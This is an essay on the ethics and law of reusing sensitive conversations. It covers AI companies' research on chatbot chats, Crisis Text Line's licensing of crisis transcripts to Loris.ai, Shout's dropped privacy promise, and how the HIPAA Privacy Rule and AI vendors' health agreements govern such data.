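A published statistic can hurt people it doesn't identify. If a study found that night-shift nurses often told chatbots about violent thoughts, a hospital might start to distrust all its night nurses, including those who had never used a chatbot. Removing names would not prevent this, but careful reporting or asking some nurses about the study beforehand might. Tamkin and colleagues recognise such harm to groups as a risk of Clio.

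The company studies do well on some of these conditions. Knowing how often a chatbot confirms delusions is valuable, and people in distress can benefit directly. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Anthropic published its method and most of its prompts, and Sharma and colleagues used illustrative phrases in place of users' exact words.

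Company research does worse on letting people withdraw and giving them a say. Once Clio has merged the summary of Ruth's conversation into a cluster, removing it would achieve little, so she would need to be able to refuse beforehand. Tamkin and colleagues consulted civil society groups, and OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians. These groups and clinicians can speak about people like Ruth, but a panel of users who had been through a crisis might object to different things.

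A company could give users separate settings for research and training. Anthropic already offers a similar choice in Anthropic Interviewer, a project in which people answer questions for research. Anthropic says it shares their de-identified answers according to choices they make during the session. Extending this to ordinary chats would make the samples less representative, but a company could measure the bias by comparing aggregate statistics, such as average chat length, for people who refused and people who did not.

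### The case for studying chats without consent

The companies' best defence is that nobody else can measure these harms. Outside researchers can study WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, but it leans towards casual and creative use. They can also survey users, but people may not recognise the harm. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to chats with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. Someone whose chatbot agrees that the secret services are following him may be very pleased with the conversation, and may also be especially unlikely to consent to research.

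This is a convincing reason to count such conversations without asking each person. Pisani and colleagues go further, arguing that academic researchers have a duty to work with technology companies so that the data do good rather than harm. But it doesn't follow that a company should be the only judge of its own research. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the studies in its pilot, and Imperial College London tested whether the results exposed anyone. A privacy test can't determine whether a study is worth doing or fair to the people in it. Eysenbach recommends ethics boards of independent academics with no stake in the company's success.

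Review by an independent board would take some time, and a slow board could delay urgent safety work. A company could reduce the delay by having the board approve each type of study once, such as anonymous counts from random samples, and individually review only studies that follow particular people or focus on flagged chats. Companies would also have less freedom to decide quietly which harms to measure.

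### What people are willing to accept

The available evidence suggests that people care about who uses their data and why. Eysenbach cites research showing that people generally distrust the use of health data by technology and drug companies more than its use purely for research. In *The One-Way Mirror* (2016), a British study for the Wellcome Trust, a little over half of the public supported giving commercial organisations access to anonymised health data for research, and about a quarter opposed it. Participants were much more hostile to its use by insurers and marketers.

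Those findings don't show whether people object to companies or to what companies usually do with data. David Grande and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Public Preferences About Secondary Uses of Electronic Health Information* (2013). They asked more than 3,000 American adults to rate scenarios that varied the user, the purpose and the sensitivity of the data. The purpose mattered most, followed by the user. People might therefore accept a company's study of suicide risk more readily than a university's study of how to sell things to lonely people.

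People may also object to research they didn't know was possible. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed Twitter users for *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018). Few had realised that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should need permission. Their answers depended on who was doing the research and what it was about. Tweets are public, so people might object more strongly to research on private chats.

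None of these surveys asked about chatbots, and company research on chats doesn't fit neatly into their categories. A study of emotional dependence can be used to warn the public, but it can also show a company what keeps people talking. Users might accept the first purpose and reject the second, even though both use the same data and analysis.

Companies could ask users whether they mind having their conversations studied. In November 2024, OpenAI asked ChatGPT users 11 questions for its study with MIT. It asked whether they could tell ChatGPT things that they didn't feel comfortable sharing with other people, but not whether they minded OpenAI studying those conversations.

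## Crisis Text Line and the licensing of crisis conversations

Ruth could have texted a crisis line that night instead of opening a chatbot. In the United States, she might have reached Crisis Text Line, a charity whose trained volunteers answer messages from people in distress at any hour. The charity would have stored her conversation. In 2018, it licensed such conversations, with names and similar details removed, to a customer-service software company run by the same person who ran the charity. The charity ended the arrangement in January 2022, three days after a news report publicised it.

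People told Crisis Text Line's volunteers much the same things that they now tell chatbots, although the service wasn't monitoring an AI system. The case is unusually well documented because a former volunteer collected archived web pages and emails, and a board member published the reasons for her vote.

### The research programme and its promise

Crisis Text Line opened its service in August 2013, and by January 2018 its volunteers had held more than 1.7 million conversations with about 845,000 people. Researchers wanted to study these conversations, and in February 2016 the charity invited universities to apply for access under a pilot programme, supported by about $960,000 from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health funder.

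*Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019) describes Crisis Text Line's strict rules for sharing data with academic researchers. Staff and a 15-member data ethics committee screened more than 100 applications and accepted 20. Each team needed approval from its university's ethics board, and the university had to sign an agreement with the charity. The charity removed names, addresses and social media handles, and obscured other details that could identify a texter, such as the name of their university. Researchers worked on a remote computer that blocked copying and exporting, and each team could see only the data it needed, for up to a year. Projects could not serve for-profit ventures or plan to make money from their results.

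The charity announced the ban on commercial use in a list of questions and answers for applicants. Asked whether it was selling the data, it replied "Nope. Heck no" and added "no commercial use. Never ever ever", according to Reierson (2024) in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*. Tim Reierson, the former volunteer who collected the archived pages, found that by July 29, 2017, the page's address led to a statement of the charity's data philosophy that did not include the promise.

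On August 3 the charity told its ethics committee that the programme would close at the end of September. Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues attribute the closure to cost. Maintaining the system was at least as expensive as building it, and supporting the researchers took more staff time than the charity had expected. The charity decided to work with a few trusted partners and resident researchers instead.

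### Loris.ai

According to public records, the company, Loris.ai, was created on November 16, 2017, and its licence to use the transcripts dates from January 10, 2018. Nancy Lublin, the charity's founder and chief executive, was also chief executive of Loris. The charity was open about the connection. In a blog post quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, it wrote of Loris, "We literally own it", and presented the company as a new way to fund charities. Politico later reported that Loris had also promised the charity a share of its revenue.

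The best account of the board's reasoning is *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) by danah boyd, a scholar of technology and privacy who was a founding board member and voted for Loris. Volunteers had told the board that their training also helped them at work and at home, and Lublin proposed selling similar training to companies. The charity needed money. Large technology companies were sending people in crisis to its line while paying little or nothing towards the cost. Insurers and others wanted to buy its data, but the board refused to sell it.

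The board rejected plans to give Loris full access to the charity's systems. It agreed to controlled access to scrubbed data, under terms modelled on those for researchers. The charity kept a significant share of the company, which it could sell or draw dividends from. Some directors saw Loris mainly as a way to reduce financial risk. boyd hoped that if more people learned the counsellors' skills, fewer would need a crisis line. She has since written that she would not vote for the arrangement again.

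Loris's security terms may have matched the researchers', but the researchers had been forbidden to work for profit-making ventures, and Loris was one. Its product was also quite different from what boyd had hoped for. It helped customer-service agents judge how frustrated customers were and calm them down, according to Reierson's petition, *Ask Crisis Text Line to Reform Its Data Ethics* (2021).

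### How the arrangement ended

Reierson volunteered from April 2020 to August 2021 and first objected from inside the charity. By his account, managers warned him to stop or lose his position, and the charity cut off his login within hours after he tried to share his objections in a forum for volunteers and staff. boyd emailed him that the board had already considered the issue and that his actions could cause harm. He started his petition in September 2021.

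Few people noticed until January 28, 2022, when Politico reported that Loris was using the conversations to create and market customer-service software. Crisis Text Line at first defended its practices in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, stressing that it did not sell or share personally identifiable data with any company and citing the 2019 paper in support.

Crisis Text Line also cited the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group that had called it "a model steward of personal data". EPIC (2022) objected, explaining that it had written those words in 2018, when the charity was asking the Federal Communications Commission for access to callers' locations in emergencies. EPIC had based them on a conversation about sharing data with academics, in which the charity hadn't mentioned Loris.

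EPIC published its objection on January 31. The same day, Brendan Carr, an FCC commissioner, wrote to both organisations and demanded that they stop. That evening the charity announced that it had ended the relationship, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*.

Crisis Text Line wrote in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) that it had asked Loris to delete the data, and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. This is consistent with boyd's account, in which staff complaints in June 2020 led to a change of leadership and the board froze the agreement, intending to reconsider it in 2022. The licence therefore remained in place, unused, for about two years because the board had more urgent problems. The charity's announcement does not mention the software Loris had already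 built, or any models it may have trained on the transcripts.

In March 2022 Carr asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to investigate how the charity obtained consent. The FTC generally keeps its investigations confidential and had announced no action against either organisation by the end of 2024. The main law it enforces does not cover most charities, so it would have had an easier case against Loris.

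### The dispute in the journal

In November 2021, Reierson wrote a complaint asking the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* to look again at the 2019 paper, which it had published. The journal published a shortened version of the complaint in December 2024, followed by replies from the paper's authors and from Dena Trujillo, the charity's current chief executive.

Reierson first objected to the paper's treatment of consent. The paper reported that the charity sent texters a link to "easy-to-understand" terms before every conversation. Reierson found it implausible that people in crisis would understand them, and pointed out that the terms gave the charity broad control of the data for any purpose. Pisani and colleagues conceded that the terms could have been simpler. They had regarded the terms as a way to inform people, and had relied on university ethics boards to judge whether consent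 was adequate. Eysenbach, the journal's editor, accepted that a link to terms is not necessarily informed consent, but didn't think the paper had presented it as a standard for consent.

This answer is reasonable for the research programme, where every project needed an ethics board's approval. It doesn't help justify Loris's licence, and nobody in the exchange claims that an ethics board reviewed the licence.

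Reierson argued that research on children must meet stricter rules, which the paper hardly discussed. The authors again pointed to ethics boards. But the extra federal protections for children apply only to research on human subjects, a category that often excludes studies of de-identified records. The main US law on children's online data does not apply either, because it exempts nonprofits such as Crisis Text Line.

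Volunteers wrote a large part of every transcript, and Reierson considers them research subjects too. In July 2022 he asked the charity's lawyers whether volunteers had consented to research, but he received no reply. That October he found a new privacy policy for volunteers, which applied only to the future. In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, Trujillo (2025) countered that volunteers had always had to accept the charity's general policy, which disclosed that the charity might share anonymised data with researchers. She did not claim that the policy also disclosed sharing data with a company.

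The fourth dispute was about the authors' ties to the charity. Two of them sat on its clinical advisory board and seven on its data ethics committee, but the paper's conflict-of-interest statement mentioned neither role. The authors replied that unpaid advice to a nonprofit is not a conflict of interest, and that an appendix had listed the committee's members. The editors disagreed with the first point in a note they inserted into the authors' reply. The journal had required authors to declare advisory posts since 2017. It rewrote the statement in a *Correction* (2024), but found no attempt to deceive and no grounds for retraction.

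More importantly, the correction also disclosed that two of the authors knew about the Loris licence when they submitted the paper. They were Bob Filbin, the charity's chief data scientist, and Shairi Turner, its chief medical officer. The authors' reply had assured readers that nobody on the charity's data advisory board knew about Loris, and the correction states that the ethics committee did not know either. Yet it also names Filbin as the committee's chair, so the chair knew about the licence, although the outside members may well not have.

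The paper does not mention Loris. It reports that the charity had considered setting up a separate company to share data with researchers and had decided against it. That may be accurate, but by then the charity had spun off Loris to use the same data for profit.

Trujillo also said in the charity's defence that it had never made money from personally identifiable information and had gained nothing financially from Loris. She added that the company did not exist during the pilot and took no data after early 2020. All of this may be true, but it is incomplete. The charity owned part of Loris and hoped for income from it, so the lack of gain reflects how the business went, not what the charity intended. And although Loris came later, the charity removed the promise in July 2017, while researchers were still using the data. Trujillo also disclosed that she had worked for Omidyar Network, which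 invested in Loris, though she never held shares in Loris.

Eysenbach suggested that the charity's "cardinal mistake" was to tell people it would never share data commercially and then change course. He treated Loris as a separate debate that did not invalidate the paper's guidelines. The guidelines would still be a good starting point for another charity, but they depended on the goodwill of the organisation that adopted them. The charity chose the committee, controlled the data and could close the programme at any time. As Reierson observed, public opinion was the only safeguard the paper offered against the charity changing its mind.

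### Consent in a crisis

A person in crisis can often make decisions, and many people text the line about bullying or family conflict rather than a suicide attempt. The difficulty is what the charity asks of them. Ruth would have received a link to a legal document when she was least likely to read it, and she could not use the service if she disagreed with any of it. By texting, she plainly agreed to let a volunteer read her messages and help her, but it is a stretch to infer that she also agreed to help a company calm angry customers.

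boyd did not pretend otherwise. "A ToS is not consent," she wrote, using the abbreviation for terms of service, and she had advised her colleagues to assume that nobody would read the terms. She had other reasons for using the data. The charity taught new counsellors from earlier conversations, and studied opening messages so that when the line was busy, it could answer first the people most likely to be in immediate danger. She thought it would have been unethical not to train counsellors this way.

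Most texters would probably agree with her about both uses, so a lack of real consent cannot be enough to condemn a secondary use. But without that consent, the organisation can't justify a use by pointing to its terms, and needs a better justification. There is an excellent one for using the data in triage, because the next person to text may live as a result. The case for using it in customer-service software is much weaker, even if some of the revenue would have paid for counsellors.

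For a use like that, the charity could have asked people for permission afterwards. Crisis Text Line already offers texters a survey when the conversation ends, and it could include a question about sharing, with no answer counting as a refusal. Sending the question a week later would give people more time to recover, but an abusive partner or a parent might see the message.

Asking texters for permission would have shrunk the dataset. At Shout, a similar British text line, texters completed a survey after 13.75% of conversations. If texters had given permission for the same share of Crisis Text Line's 1.7 million conversations, Loris could have used about 234,000 of them. The number might have been much lower, since answering a survey is not the same as agreeing to share a transcript. Even so, it might have been enough for software that only had to recognise frustration.

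### Shout's promise in Britain

The charity Mental Health Innovations launched Shout in May 2019 with money from the Royal Foundation, the charity of Prince William and his wife. In March 2020 Shout promised on its website that individual conversations "cannot and will not ever be shared". The New Daily's *Royals’ mental health helpline exposed user conversations* reports that the promise had gone from the site by late 2021.

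That December, researchers at Imperial College London and Mental Health Innovations published *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale* (Liu, Peach and colleagues, 2021), a study of Shout's transcripts. They drew on 271,445 conversations from February 2018 to April 2020, containing more than 10.8 million messages, and analysed about 186,000 after discarding very short and very long ones. The promise was on Shout's website throughout March 2020, which falls within the study period.

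An ethics board approved the study. Before the researchers saw the text, Shout removed names, phone numbers and addresses by comparing it with a list of words. The researchers could read the text only on a secure server. The study aimed to learn whether volunteers followed their training and which groups the service was reaching, and it had no commercial purpose.

To answer the second question, Liu and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose texters had completed the survey, to predict from a whole conversation whether someone was 13 or under, had an autism diagnosis or was non-binary. They could then estimate how common these groups were among the large majority who had not filled in the survey. This is useful to a service that wants to know whether children are texting it. But the researchers were also using software to guess facts about people that they had not given in answer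 to any question. Few texters could have expected this.

When British newspapers reported on the study in February 2022, Shout (2022) responded that it shared only anonymised data and that "researchers cannot access complete conversations". But Liu and colleagues describe classifying "full conversations". An ordinary reader would take Shout's statement to mean that researchers saw only extracts, though Shout may have meant that a conversation is no longer complete once the names are removed. The UK's data protection regulator was reportedly assessing whether Shout and its parent charity had mishandled people's data.

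### Changing a promise about data already collected

Both charities replaced a strong promise with a weaker one. An organisation may do this for future conversations, since anyone who dislikes the new rule can stay away. But people who have already written can't take their words back, and most will never learn that the rule has changed.

A defender of Crisis Text Line could argue that it made its promise to researchers, on a page few texters would have visited, while the terms it sent to texters allowed broad use. On this view, if nobody texted because of the promise, the charity misled nobody by dropping it. The argument has some merit, but it overlooks other people who may have relied on the promise. Researchers described the project to their ethics boards while the promise was in force, and volunteers gave their time to a charity that publicly ruled out selling what they wrote. People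 who are promised "never" also have reason to think they don't need to check again. The argument is weaker still for Shout, which made its promise in answer to questions about privacy.

The FTC has treated such changes as a violation in ordinary commerce. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then rented it out, and later applied a looser policy to information it had already collected. Gateway settled the case, which involved identifiable details and so isn't a precedent for anonymized transcripts, but the moral objection applies whether or not a name is attached.

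The charity could easily have kept its promise. Every conversation has a date, so it could have licensed only those from after the change and given new texters clear notice, although Loris would have had to wait for its data.

### Which wrongs stand on their own

Crisis Text Line's conduct involved at least five possible wrongs, though critics tend to present it as a single betrayal. Shout's case shows that some of these wrongs can occur without the others.

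| Possible wrong | Crisis Text Line | Shout | Possible cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid consent | Link to terms before each conversation | Link to terms before each conversation | Ask afterwards and take silence as a refusal |
| Broken promise | No commercial use, "never ever ever" | Individual conversations never shared | Keep older conversations under the old rule |
| Commercial purpose | Customer-service software | None | License training methods, not transcripts |
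| Conflict of interest | One chief executive for both organisations | Charity staff were co-authors, openly named | Have independent directors decide |
| Bypassed ethics committee | Outside members apparently not told | None, since an ethics board approved the study | Consult the committee before signing |

Breaking the promise is still wrong even if every other problem is fixed, as Shout's case shows. Its study had a public purpose and an ethics board's approval, but people were still right to object that the charity had told them this would never happen. The harm was smaller than at Crisis Text Line because the results could help the people who texted.

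The lack of valid consent also remains a problem, though how serious it is depends on how the data is used. Even if Crisis Text Line had made no promise, had no stake in Loris and had won its committee's approval, it would still have given a company people's painful conversations without asking them, for a purpose that did little to help them.

Commercial purpose is the hardest to judge. EPIC supported giving academics scrubbed or aggregate data but opposed commercial use. It held that commercial use violates the intimacy of these conversations however well the charity removes the names, and that no statement in the terms can fix this. This distinction is hard to apply because academic research can also have commercial uses. According to Reierson, one of the pilot's research papers named customer service as a possible application of its findings. A company could read that paper and build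 much the same product as Loris, but it would never hold the transcripts, and anyone else could read the paper too.

EPIC is right that terms of service can't solve the problem, but real consent might. If Ruth had recovered, been asked plainly whether her words could be used for customer-service software, and said yes, the company probably wouldn't wrong her by using them. It might still wrong the volunteer who answered her, unless the volunteer had also agreed. The charity would also have a new reason to prolong conversations and collect more detail, which could make the service worse for everyone. These concerns justify limits on commercial use, but they don't seem strong enough to justify banning it when people have freely agreed.

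The conflict of interest matters mainly because, with Lublin on both sides of the deal, the charity could easily have accepted poor terms or overlooked its texters' interests. But an independent chief executive might have signed the same licence, and texters would have found it just as objectionable.

Likewise, the ethics committee's approval would not have made the terms easier to read or released the charity from its promise. Consulting it would still have been worthwhile, because people with no stake in Loris would have asked why the charity had changed its mind. Expertise on the board wasn't a substitute, because although boyd had studied privacy for years, saw the risks and argued against some of the proposals, she was also responsible for keeping the charity solvent.

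### The safeguards since 2022

Texters can have their conversations and personal details erased by sending DELETE to Crisis Text Line or LOOFAH to Shout. boyd writes that Crisis Text Line's board had adopted a code word long before the scandal, but it was in the terms, and counsellors learned to explain it to anyone who asked. The charity now mentions the code word in a short summary at the top of its privacy policy. This is an improvement, but texters still have to know that their data might be shared before they think of deleting it.

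The right to deletion also has limits. Under Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the charity can refuse a deletion request for reasons including legal obligations and impracticality. It cannot recall anonymised data it has already shared. It keeps identifiable information for up to seven years, then either deletes it or removes the identifying details and keeps the rest indefinitely. Ruth could text DELETE, but the policy describes no similar way for Peter to remove what she wrote about him.

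Trujillo reports that since 2023 an ethics board has also overseen the charity's own research. Outside researchers already needed approval from their universities. Neither kind of review would necessarily cover another deal like the one with Loris, because licensing transcripts to a software company may not count as research.

The policy itself would not prevent one. It allows the charity to share non-identifiable data with third parties "for any reason", and changes to the policy take effect as soon as the charity posts them.

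## US health privacy law and its rules for secondary use

Crisis Text Line could license its transcripts without asking the people who wrote them, but a hospital that did the same with identifiable patient records would break federal law. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) directed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write privacy standards if Congress did not pass a privacy law in time, and Congress did not. The resulting Privacy Rule created the first federal standards of this kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*. Most hospitals and insurers have had to follow it since April 2003. The rule addresses the possible uses of a sensitive record one by one, which AI companies' policies rarely do.

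### Who has to follow the Privacy Rule

The HIPAA Privacy Rule binds "covered entities": health plans, clearinghouses that process billing data, and health care providers that send bills or similar transactions electronically. It also binds their business associates, the companies that handle patients' information on their behalf. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) defines business associates to include companies that do data analysis, quality assurance or patient safety work for covered entities. A business associate must sign a business associate agreement (BAA) that limits what it may do with the information. Its subcontractors must accept the same limits, and the Department of Health and Human Services can penalise a business associate directly.

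Protected health information is identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care that a covered entity or business associate holds. Most chatbot providers are neither, so what Ruth writes about suicide to a general chatbot is not protected health information, though the same words sent to her hospital would be.

### Which uses need permission

A covered entity may use protected information only in ways that the rule permits or requires. Under section 164.506, it does not need the patient's permission to use the information for treatment, payment or "health care operations", a long list of activities involved in running a health organisation. The rule HHS published in 2000 required most providers to get a patient's written consent for these uses, but HHS made that consent optional in 2002, before hospitals had to comply.

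Most other uses require an authorization, a signed form that states the information, the recipient, the purpose and the expiration. The patient can revoke it, and a hospital generally can't refuse to treat someone who won't sign. Signing one is much closer to informed consent than accepting terms of service is.

Suppose Ruth had written her messages about Peter to a hospital's chatbot. The hospital would need the following for each later use:

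| What the hospital wants to do | What it needs | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Have a nurse call Ruth | No authorization, because this is treatment | 164.506 |
| Check whether the chatbot misses suicidal messages | No authorization, because this is operations | 164.506 |
| Warn Peter or the police | A good-faith belief that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat | 164.512(j) |
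| Study suicidal patients and publish the results | Authorization, a board's waiver, a limited data set or de-identified records | 164.508, 164.512(i), 164.514 |
| Sell identifiable transcripts | An authorization that discloses the payment | 164.502(a)(5)(ii) |
| Sell de-identified transcripts | Nothing further | 164.502(d) |

Unlike OpenAI under its referral rule, the hospital could warn Peter directly, because HIPAA allows disclosure to the target of a threat.

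The ban on sales has exceptions, including one for a researcher who pays only the reasonable cost of preparing the data. HHS counts benefits in kind as payment, so a hospital couldn't avoid the ban by taking shares in a software company instead of money. Even if Crisis Text Line had been a covered entity, the ban would not have stopped its deal with Loris, provided it had de-identified the transcripts properly.

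A hospital needs authorization for most uses of psychotherapy notes, including many that would otherwise count as treatment or operations. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's reprint of the rule, defines them as notes in which a mental health professional documents or analyses a counselling conversation, and which are kept apart from the rest of the patient's record. The transcript of Ruth's conversation with the hospital's chatbot would not qualify, because no professional recorded it, so it would have weaker protection than her therapist's separate notes on the same feelings.

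### Research on patient records

HIPAA's research provisions apply "regardless of the source of funding", according to the regulation as quoted in Emory University's *Waiver or Alteration of HIPAA*. A hospital therefore can't avoid them by funding its own study, whereas an AI company can usually avoid the Common Rule that way.

An ethics board or a privacy board (a committee that reviews waiver requests) can waive the requirement for patient authorization if asking every patient is impractical. The study must pose no more than minimal risk to privacy, according to Tennessee Tech's *Full Waiver of HIPAA Authorization Requirements*. To meet this condition, researchers need an adequate plan to protect identifiers and another to destroy them at the earliest opportunity, unless there is a health, research or legal reason to keep them. They must also promise in writing not to reuse the information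 or pass it on, with a few exceptions such as oversight of the study. The board must also find that the study could not practicably go ahead without the waiver or without the protected information.

The promise not to reuse the records would be especially useful for monitoring data. An AI company that obtained flagged chats to study suicide could not later use those copies to investigate accounts or develop an unrelated product.

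A hospital can instead share a limited data set, which omits names, phone numbers, email addresses and other direct identifiers but may keep dates, cities and ZIP codes. HIPAA requires no waiver for this, but the recipient must sign a data use agreement. The agreement sets out who may use the data and for what, and forbids the recipient to identify or contact the people in the data.

A hospital can use arrangements like this to supply training data for AI. The University of Chicago Medical Center gave Google several years of patient records, without names but with dates and doctors' free-text notes, to develop software that predicts patients' health. The agreement barred Google from identifying anyone. A patient sued in 2019, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that he had no standing because he had not plausibly alleged that anyone had identified him or was likely to. HIPAA itself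 gives patients no right to sue over a violation, so they depend largely on HHS and state attorneys general to enforce it.

### Where quality improvement becomes research

A hospital needs neither authorization nor a waiver to use patient data to improve its own services. Federal regulations (eCFR) list quality assessment and improvement among health care operations, provided that "generalizable knowledge is not the primary purpose" of any study. Research is a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to such knowledge.

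The same work can count as quality improvement or research, depending on its main purpose. Suppose a hospital takes 500 conversations that its chatbot flagged for suicide risk, asks psychiatrists to judge them, and compares their judgements with the flags. This is quality improvement if the hospital mainly wants to fix its chatbot. If it mainly wants to teach other hospitals how well such flags work, the project is research and needs authorization or one of the alternatives. When HHS issued the rule, it recognised that a hospital might start with one aim and end up with the other, and advised hospitals to document the change.

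Safety monitoring at AI companies raises the same problem. For example, Anthropic used Clio to find errors in its own classifiers and then published what it learned. Under HIPAA's test, the status of that work would depend on whether its main purpose was to improve the classifiers or to publish findings. The company would decide that itself, and an outsider would find the decision hard to dispute.

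Perversely, under this test a hospital needs the board's review only if it sets out to share its findings. The privacy risk to Ruth depends mostly on who reads her transcript, how long they keep it and what else they can link it to. Publishing a table of error rates adds little to that risk. If the same test applied to AI companies, it would give them a reason to publish less about how their monitoring fails.

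### How a record leaves the rule

Once a record counts as de-identified, the Privacy Rule no longer limits its use. Section 164.514 offers two methods.

The method known as safe harbor is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier to remove:

- names, most geographic details smaller than a state, and all parts of dates except the year, as well as ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and internet addresses
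- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers, fingerprints and other biometrics, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient.

Under the other method, expert determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that the risk of a recipient identifying someone is "very small" and documents the analysis. The expert can allow the hospital to keep details that it would have to remove under the checklist, such as the month of a visit.

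HHS designed the checklist mainly for records with fields, and it is awkward to apply to free text such as Ruth's chat. The list covers identifiers of the patient and of her "relatives, employers, or household members", so the hospital would have to remove her employer's name. Peter is only a colleague, so on a literal reading his name could stay unless the hospital knew that it could identify Ruth or treated it as a unique characteristic of hers. Any careful hospital would remove his name, but the list does not clearly require this to protect Peter.

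A business associate may de-identify records for its own purposes only if its agreement allows this. With that permission, an AI vendor can de-identify patients' chats and use them as training data without HIPAA restrictions. Patients don't have to consent, and most won't see the agreement.

### Ruth's chat in three settings

If Ruth writes to her hospital's chatbot, and a vendor runs it under a business associate agreement, HIPAA covers both the transcript and any flags the vendor adds to it. The vendor can flag her messages for the hospital and help it test the flags. If its agreement permits, the vendor can also combine records from several hospitals to analyse how well their chatbots work. It needs Ruth's authorization to train a general product on her identifiable transcript for its own benefit. If a reviewer at the vendor sees a threat to Peter in her messages, the vendor would normally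 tell the hospital, which would decide whether to warn him.

If Ruth writes instead to a wellness app she downloaded herself, HIPAA usually doesn't apply. But if her insurer hires the same company to offer the app to its members, the company becomes a business associate and HIPAA covers what she writes there. Few users could tell from the screen which arrangement applied to them.

A general chatbot is usually outside HIPAA, even when it has health features. JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* explains that the consumer service is not subject to HIPAA because OpenAI does not provide it as a covered entity or business associate. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* takes the same view of direct-to-consumer health chatbots in general.

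If Ruth herself connects her hospital file to ChatGPT, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but not OpenAI's. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at EPIC, called this loss of protection "dangerous" in an interview with The Record.

In November 2026, HHS finalised an update to the HIPAA Privacy Rule that gives patients faster access to their records and sets rules for sharing them with apps (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). The health technology specialists interviewed for Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) welcomed the changes and wanted records that AI could use more easily. Easier access helps patients, who often struggle to get their own files, but more medical records will probably end up with companies that HIPAA does not cover.

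### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer health organisations

OpenAI and Anthropic sign business associate agreements, but only for certain products. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Clinicians and several other services. Anthropic offers an agreement for its Enterprise plan and for its API, the interface through which other companies build on Claude. Customers on Team and individual plans can't enable HIPAA coverage, according to Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*.

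Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's standard terms seem to suit a chatbot that talks to patients. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) forbids customers to create accounts for patients directly on OpenAI's services. A November 2024 version of OpenAI's agreement also requires that only trained and qualified people use the services for health care. *Before You Put PHI Into Claude* (Spencer, 2026) reports that Anthropic's guide bars any communication with patients through its services. Spencer works for a company that sells a rival health product, but he bases this claim on the guide itself. The vendor of Ruth's hospital chatbot might therefore need to negotiate special terms or run an open model on its own computers.

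The two companies also handle safety monitoring differently under these agreements. OpenAI's API customers must use an arrangement in which OpenAI does not log their content for abuse monitoring or human review. Software can still screen the content, and OpenAI may keep the resulting scores "indefinitely", along with dates, counts and the types of classifier that produced them. These records can't include the content or a summary of it, but the guide doesn't say whether they can include a user identifier, so it is unclear whether a score could be traced to Ruth.

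If OpenAI's employees don't read Ruth's messages, somebody else has to watch for danger. OpenAI makes customers responsible for monitoring their own users. That seems right for a hospital, which has clinicians and can call her, but a small clinic might have no one on duty at two in the morning.

Anthropic's two-year limit for keeping flagged chats applies even under a HIPAA arrangement, according to its *API and data retention*. HIPAA sets no maximum retention period for medical records, so this doesn't violate HIPAA on its face. But the Privacy Rule generally requires a business associate to return or destroy protected health information when its contract ends, if feasible, and keeping a flagged chat for safety reasons could complicate this.

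Anthropic lists flagged content among the things that HIPAA readiness "does not cover". The section this entry refers to discusses only retention, and a contract can't change whether federal law protects a record. But a customer could read the entry as meaning that a flag removes the agreement's protections from a patient's words, so Anthropic should state that flagged patient data keeps all its protections except those on retention.

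Anthropic's newest models require 30 days of data retention but are still available to HIPAA customers in several configurations, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*. Complying with HIPAA, which governs how a company may use and protect the data it holds, is a separate choice from holding no data at all (zero data retention).

OpenAI doesn't train on data from ChatGPT for Healthcare, and Anthropic doesn't train on data retained through its API unless the customer expressly permits it. But Spencer reports that Anthropic can use limited customer content, including patient information, to support its trust and safety controls. OpenAI's 2024 agreement lets it use patient information for its own "proper management and administration", a phrase taken from the Privacy Rule. That would probably cover stopping an attack on OpenAI's systems, but training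 a suicide classifier for all its customers would be much harder to justify.

### What the companies promise consumers

When OpenAI introduced its consumer health features in January 2026, it promised to keep the information separate from other chats and not to train its models on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on November 19, the company still doesn't train its foundation models on the records that users connect. But depending on the user's settings, it may use conversations that refer to those records, and content derived from them, to improve its models. If a user discussed a blood test from a connected record, OpenAI could train on the result as it appeared in the conversation, but not on the record itself.

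OpenAI also uses the information to prevent misuse, and may disclose it to protect users or the public. It promises not to sell it.

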